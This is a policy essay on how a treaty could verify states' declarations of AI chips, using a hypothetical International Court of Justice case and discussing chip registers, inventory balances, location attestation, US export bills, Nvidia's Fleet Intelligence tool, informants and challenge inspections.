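Past cases at the International Court of Justice suggest that a state can win on a lesser claim when it can't prove its most serious one. Britain failed to prove that Albania had laid the mines that damaged its ships or plotted with Yugoslavia to lay them, but won because Albania had failed to warn of them. The Court found that Serbia had breached its duties to prevent genocide and to cooperate with the war-crimes tribunal, though Bosnia failed to prove that Serbia had committed genocide itself. In the Armed Activities case, the Court didn't find that Uganda had a policy of plundering Congolese resources, but held it responsible for looting by its soldiers and for failing to prevent looting in Ituri, which it occupied.

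### A ruling on an imaginary file

Suppose State B has declared 50,000 AI chips and listed their serial numbers. State A accuses it of hiding another 20,000 in a northern data centre and claims that B's defence ministry bought them. The treaty requires each state to list all the chips on its territory and gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction.

A's file begins with a manufacturer's invoices for 1,000 H100 servers, each with eight chips, sold to a trading company in a third country for $280 million. That country's customs service certifies that 600 of them left for B declared as "storage equipment", and the airline has delivery receipts for 480. A private company in B paid the trading company. A broker wrote in a message that all 1,000 servers had reached B, and later pleaded guilty in A's courts. The northern data centre sent one baseboard abroad for repair because one of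 its eight chips had failed, but the other seven still work. Satellite images suggest that the data centre uses about five megawatts. The figure of 20,000 chips comes from an intelligence estimate whose sources A won't disclose.

Fourteen months before suing, A gave B the address and the serial numbers. B replied that it knew nothing, refused a visit and did not investigate. In court it argues that smugglers deceived it, that the chips may have broken or been moved elsewhere, and that A may have forged the documents. A reasonable court might go through the six steps as follows.

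1. The goods were AI chips. The manufacturer's invoices are good evidence, and experts whom the Court appoints confirm the identity of the seven working chips from the keys built into them. The judges accept this step.

2. They left under a false destination. The buyer had promised to keep the servers, and the customs entries misdescribe them. The judges accept this too, but it only helps to explain how the chips travelled, because B's duty would be the same if A had licensed the sale.

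3. They reached B. The airline's receipts establish this for 480 servers, and the repaired baseboard comes from one of them. A customs officer from the third country testifies and produces the complete series of entries, which removes much of the suspicion of forgery. For another 120 servers there is an exit entry but no delivery record. The judges think that these probably arrived, but leave them out. They also leave out the remaining 400, for which there is only the broker's word.

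4. A known number arrived. The 480 servers held 3,840 chips, and B's list includes none of their serial numbers. Breakage might have removed about 17 a year. B produces no export entry or second invoice to show that others left the country, so the judges reject that explanation. They disregard the estimate of 20,000 because they can't examine its basis.

5. The chips are installed and running. At about 1.3 kilowatts each, 3,840 H100s would use roughly five megawatts, which fits the satellite estimate, although ordinary servers could use as much. The repair makes it likely that the data centre was using at least one of the servers. The judges don't have to decide about the rest, because the treaty covers chips in crates as well. They make no finding that anyone trained a model.

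6. The state is responsible. The evidence doesn't connect the defence ministry to the purchase, since the only known payer is a private company, and the judges reject that claim. They find that B breached its duty to declare. B's government filed the incomplete list, and because the treaty requires a complete one, the smugglers' deception is no defence. Had the treaty required only reasonable efforts, B would still have been in breach after A gave it the address, because it made no effort to check.

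The Court orders B to add the 3,840 chips to its declaration. A also asks for compensation, arguing that the hidden chips let B's companies overtake its own. The judges refuse because A hasn't shown that its companies would have stayed ahead if B had declared the chips. The International Court of Justice refused Bosnia compensation for a similar reason, since nobody had shown that the genocide at Srebrenica would have been averted if Serbia had tried to prevent it. A has proved less than a fifth of the hidden stock it alleged. If the treaty had banned only government purchases, A would have lost the whole case on the same file.

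## Treaty rules that would make the records easier to rely on

In that imaginary case, State A could prove delivery of only 480 of the 1,000 servers in its file, because nobody had to track them after the first sale. A treaty could oblige companies and states to track them. It could also create other duties that would have helped A, but each would require the states that accepted it to spend money or give up some secrecy or control.

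### A register of chips

A register would list every AI chip by serial number from the day it left the factory, with its model, its owner and the building that housed it. The seller and the buyer would both have to report each sale. A company that had secretly passed its servers on would still be their recorded owner, and would have to produce them or explain where they had gone.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips partly because only a few companies make them. Verifiers would first establish where the chips are, either through states' own reports backed by inspections or through monitoring of the factories. They would then use security cameras, or signals from the chips themselves, to check that the chips stayed there. Smugglers could defeat this by diverting chips before anyone records them, so the register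 of chips has to begin at the factory.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also have member states track new chips from production. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². On the assumptions used earlier for the Super Micro servers, 14,500 H100s would pass the upper limit in a little over two days. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep together outside a monitored building, would take almost six years to reach it. But 1,000 owners with 16 chips each would together hold more chips than the estimated Super Micro total. A register that exempted small owners would miss such a network, and including them would burden every university laboratory that has a couple of servers.

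The United States may create a national version. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a House bill called the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's current location and end user. Lawmakers have since amended the bill, so this power may not survive. The United States would also be keeping a list of other countries' chips, and an accused state could object that Washington had edited it. A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring manufacturers to give every member a hash of the full list each month. The hash wouldn't reveal any customers, but it would expose a later change to any entry.

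### Resale, scrapping and loss

The register would soon be out of date unless owners had to report every resale, scrapped chip and loss within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. Reports of each sale from both buyer and seller are better than a report from only one, but a smuggler who controlled both companies could file matching reports. The new owner should therefore have to show the chips to an inspector or allow their identities to be checked electronically.

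Reports of scrapped chips need physical evidence because a state could report working chips as dead, much as Iraq overstated how many missiles it had destroyed. Suppose a state has a million chips and reports scrapping 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, in a year. At the removal rate of 0.45 per cent mentioned earlier, about 4,500 would have failed, and the other 15,500 could be running in a hidden cluster the size of the one estimated from the Super Micro case. The treaty could require owners to hand in dead chips so that inspectors could match their numbers and destroy them. Owners would have to store broken hardware until an inspector came, and a defence ministry might not want to hand over its chips.

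### What a balance would show

Inspectors could use these reports to draw up a yearly balance, much as an accountant checks stock against purchases and sales. The figures below are invented and cover the first year's production in a group of member states.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Factory output | 1,000,000 |
| In owners' hands and declared | 958,000 |
| With manufacturers, distributors and carriers | 30,000 |
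| Scrapped, with the dead chips handed in | 2,000 |
| Lost in fires or thefts, with evidence | 1,000 |
| Unexplained | 9,000 |

The number of unexplained chips is the output minus the other four entries. If declarations gave only totals, a state could hide a gap by adding 9,000 imaginary chips. Serial numbers make this harder, because the factory would never have issued the invented numbers, and any copied from another owner's list would appear twice.

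Serial numbers would also show who last owned the missing chips. Suppose 1,000 of them belong to hundreds of owners who are each missing one or two, probably because of clerical errors, and the other 8,000 were in the 1,000 servers that the trading company bought in State A's case. The balance doesn't show that those servers went to State B, so the transit state, where the trading company is based, has to explain first. This helps the accuser because it gives the transit state its own reason to release the customs entries showing that 600 of the servers left for B.

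The balance would be much weaker for chips sold before the treaty. Manufacturers know the serial numbers they issued, but owners have since resold or scrapped many of the chips, and some of those owners have gone out of business. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. With that much uncertainty about one country in the opening balance, another 9,000 chips could easily go unnoticed. Old chips matter less as faster ones replace them, but in the treaty's first years a state could explain most discoveries of undeclared chips by claiming that someone had overlooked old hardware.

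An amnesty might persuade some owners to declare smuggled chips. A Chinese laboratory that declared smuggled H100s would give Washington their serial numbers, which would identify the first buyers. Few laboratories would do that unless the United States promised not to use the declarations in prosecutions or blacklistings. American prosecutors would then lose leads in the kind of cases that supplied the evidence for an agreement.

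Chips made inside the accused state are harder still to trace, because no foreign seller has records of them. The 16,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek's founder reportedly described would appear in a register only if China reported them or inspectors watched the factories. Counting the silicon wafers that enter a factory isn't enough, because some of the chips made on each wafer don't work. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on one wafer, so a factory that processed 10,000 wafers with a 50 per cent success rate would make 300,000 working chips. If it reported a success rate of 40 per cent, it could hide 60,000 of them. Inspectors would have to see the test results for finished chips, which are among a chipmaker's most closely guarded secrets.

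### Access to sales records

Inspectors would need to compare the register with what manufacturers and distributors sold. With a right to examine a sample of these companies' order books, delivery records and refunds, they could see whether a company had left sales out. They would choose the sample themselves, which would also answer the objection that Washington had chosen which records to share. The right has to cover distributors as well as manufacturers, because in the Keelung case the distributor that placed the order allegedly stood between Super Micro and the real buyer.

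Nvidia's customer list would be valuable to its competitors, and governments don't want rivals to know what their intelligence agencies have bought. A workable compromise might let inspectors see the model, quantity, date, serial numbers and next holder for each sale, but keep the price sealed unless that sale is disputed. Withholding prices entirely would protect commercial terms, but it would also prevent inspectors from matching payments to orders, which is how investigators connected a Hong Kong company to Hsu's second purchase.

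### Reading a chip and timing its answer

Dummy servers can carry stickers with genuine serial numbers, so treaty inspectors should be allowed to choose machines at random, switch them on and read the identity stored in each chip. Owners would have to clear their data off the machines first and would lose some working time. They would also worry about spying, with some reason. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Baker and colleagues recommend vetting and restricting any device that inspectors bring, and limiting checks to large concentrations of chips. They also warn that a chip's built-in security features may not satisfy a state that distrusts the chip's supplier.

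A location check could cover the months between visits. A trusted computer, perhaps in Singapore, sends an attestation request to a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If the reply arrives within eight milliseconds, the chip is no more than 800 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Its owner could delay the reply but couldn't make it arrive faster than the fibre allows.

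The method has two main weaknesses. Network equipment adds delay, so a check near a border may not show which side the chip is on. More seriously, as Scher and Thiergart point out, anyone who extracts the chip's private key can fake its location. A small computer in Kuala Lumpur holding that key could answer on time while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Each chip has its own key, so extracting thousands of them would be laborious unless a design flaw made it easy. But a state has far more resources for this than the smugglers in the American cases had.

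### The American bill and Nvidia's tool at the end of 2026

The Senate text of the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 and published by the U.S. Congress, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location-verification mechanism in every covered chip exported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says this version did not force companies to add tracking technology or remote shutdown. It gave the department a year to write rules on reporting unapproved movements and changes of end user, which is close to the reporting duty a treaty would need.

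Also in March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

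By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the sponsors won the approval of the last senator they needed to include it in the final text, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. The act would now require a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring" on chips sent abroad, so a company might comply by checking its customers' stock lists without testing where a chip was. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

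Nvidia launched its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that neoclouds (specialist firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Bloomberg says Megaspeed alone imported. A reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the November export rule had already added a layer of compliance for honest, vetted customers there, but that he would adopt the tool if it helped them get approval.

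The operator installs a small open-source program on each server. According to Nvidia's technical description, it reads the inventory, power use and faults, and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs. The power readings could be as useful for a treaty as the inventory, because they would show that a chip was running, which sales records can't. They would also reveal to outsiders when a company was training a model. The service can check a chip's signed identity for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for Hopper, which includes the H100s and H200s in many of the smuggling cases.

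It's less clear how well the tool checks location. Nvidia's description doesn't mention a location test, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or exactly how an audit would check location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties.

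Smugglers wouldn't run the location-reporting program on a diverted server, and a server packed in a crate can't report its location. The program would help mainly by showing that chips had stopped reporting, and only if somebody then went to look for them. Chips that a Malaysian operator leased to a Chinese company would pass every location check.

An accused state would probably not accept evidence that had passed only through Nvidia's service. The Straits Times' *China says US export bills risk disrupting chip supply chains* reports that China's Commerce Ministry objected to a group of American export-control bills in April 2026, saying that the misuse of such controls harmed the global chip industry. A treaty body could run its own copy of the checking service, but it would still depend on Nvidia's certificates for each chip. Some policymakers also want exported chips to have a remote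 off switch. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, saying it would give hackers a way in. A treaty that needs only evidence should leave out the off switch, since no government will willingly train its models on chips that a rival can turn off.

### Witnesses and suspect sites

None of these tools can find a machine that nobody has recorded. Of the six layers of checking that Baker and colleagues describe, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work need the least new technology, and they can help find hidden sites as well as check known ones. Their value depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. Tips started the Singapore inquiry and led agents to the New Jersey warehouse, which gives some support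 for relying on witnesses.

The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines if their information led to a successful case. The Commerce Department would have to keep their names confidential and open an investigation into any credible report within 60 days. Employers couldn't dismiss or harass staff who reported violations lawfully. An informant could receive $9.5 million to $28.5 million from a fine of $95 million, the amount Cadence agreed to pay.

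A treaty would need to fund rewards for informants from something other than fines, since states that break treaties seldom pay them. It would also need to give informants stronger protection. An engineer who tells foreign inspectors about a secret cluster might face prosecution as a spy, and a promise from his own government wouldn't reassure him much. He would need a way to report directly to the treaty body and a right to leave the country with his family. Large rewards would also attract invented stories, so inspectors should ask for details they can check, such as a serial number or the location of a particular hall.

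Inspectors can check such a report only if they have a right to enter the building. Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections, in which one state demands a visit to a place another hasn't declared. With weeks of notice, the owner could move the servers, although cooling equipment and heavy power connections would be harder to remove. States resist a right to enter any building at short notice because it would extend to military bases. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand challenge inspections since 1997, but none used it in the first 25 years, perhaps because a demand is an open accusation and invites one in return. Regular visits to randomly chosen large data centres would be easier to ask for, though they would miss a cluster in an unlisted building.

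### Who has to explain a gap

International courts have been reluctant to infer that documents a state withholds would count against it. A treaty could set the consequences of withholding records in advance. It could require the last recorded holder's government to explain, within a set time, any gap in the register above an agreed size. Baker and colleagues note that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a procedural violation in itself. The second option is more modest and probably easier for states to accept, because judges could find a breach without deciding what the missing chips had been used for.

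The treaty should also define what counts as an adequate explanation. For a resale abroad, it could be an export record that matches a record in the new owner's country. For a loss, it could be a police report and an insurance claim, and for scrapping, the scrapped chips themselves. Without such a list, a government could answer every question with a letter but no evidence and argue that it had complied.

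A clause like this would sometimes condemn an honest state with poor records, because small companies go bankrupt and their liquidators may sell servers without filing anything. A minimum gap of a few hundred chips would excuse most of these cases, but it would also let a patient smuggler take 200 chips at a time. The deadline involves a similar trade-off. A month is short for tracing a bankrupt company's assets, but in that time 14,500 H100s could exceed the draft agreement's training limit more than ten times over.

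If a single customs entry were enough to make another state explain missing chips, a hostile government could also abuse the clause by inventing shipments to that state. The treaty could guard against this by requiring two records from separate holders, such as an exit entry and a carrier's receipt. In State A's case, a one-record rule would have required B to account for all 600 servers (4,800 chips) that left the third country. With a two-record rule, B would have had to account for only the 480 servers that the airline had delivered.
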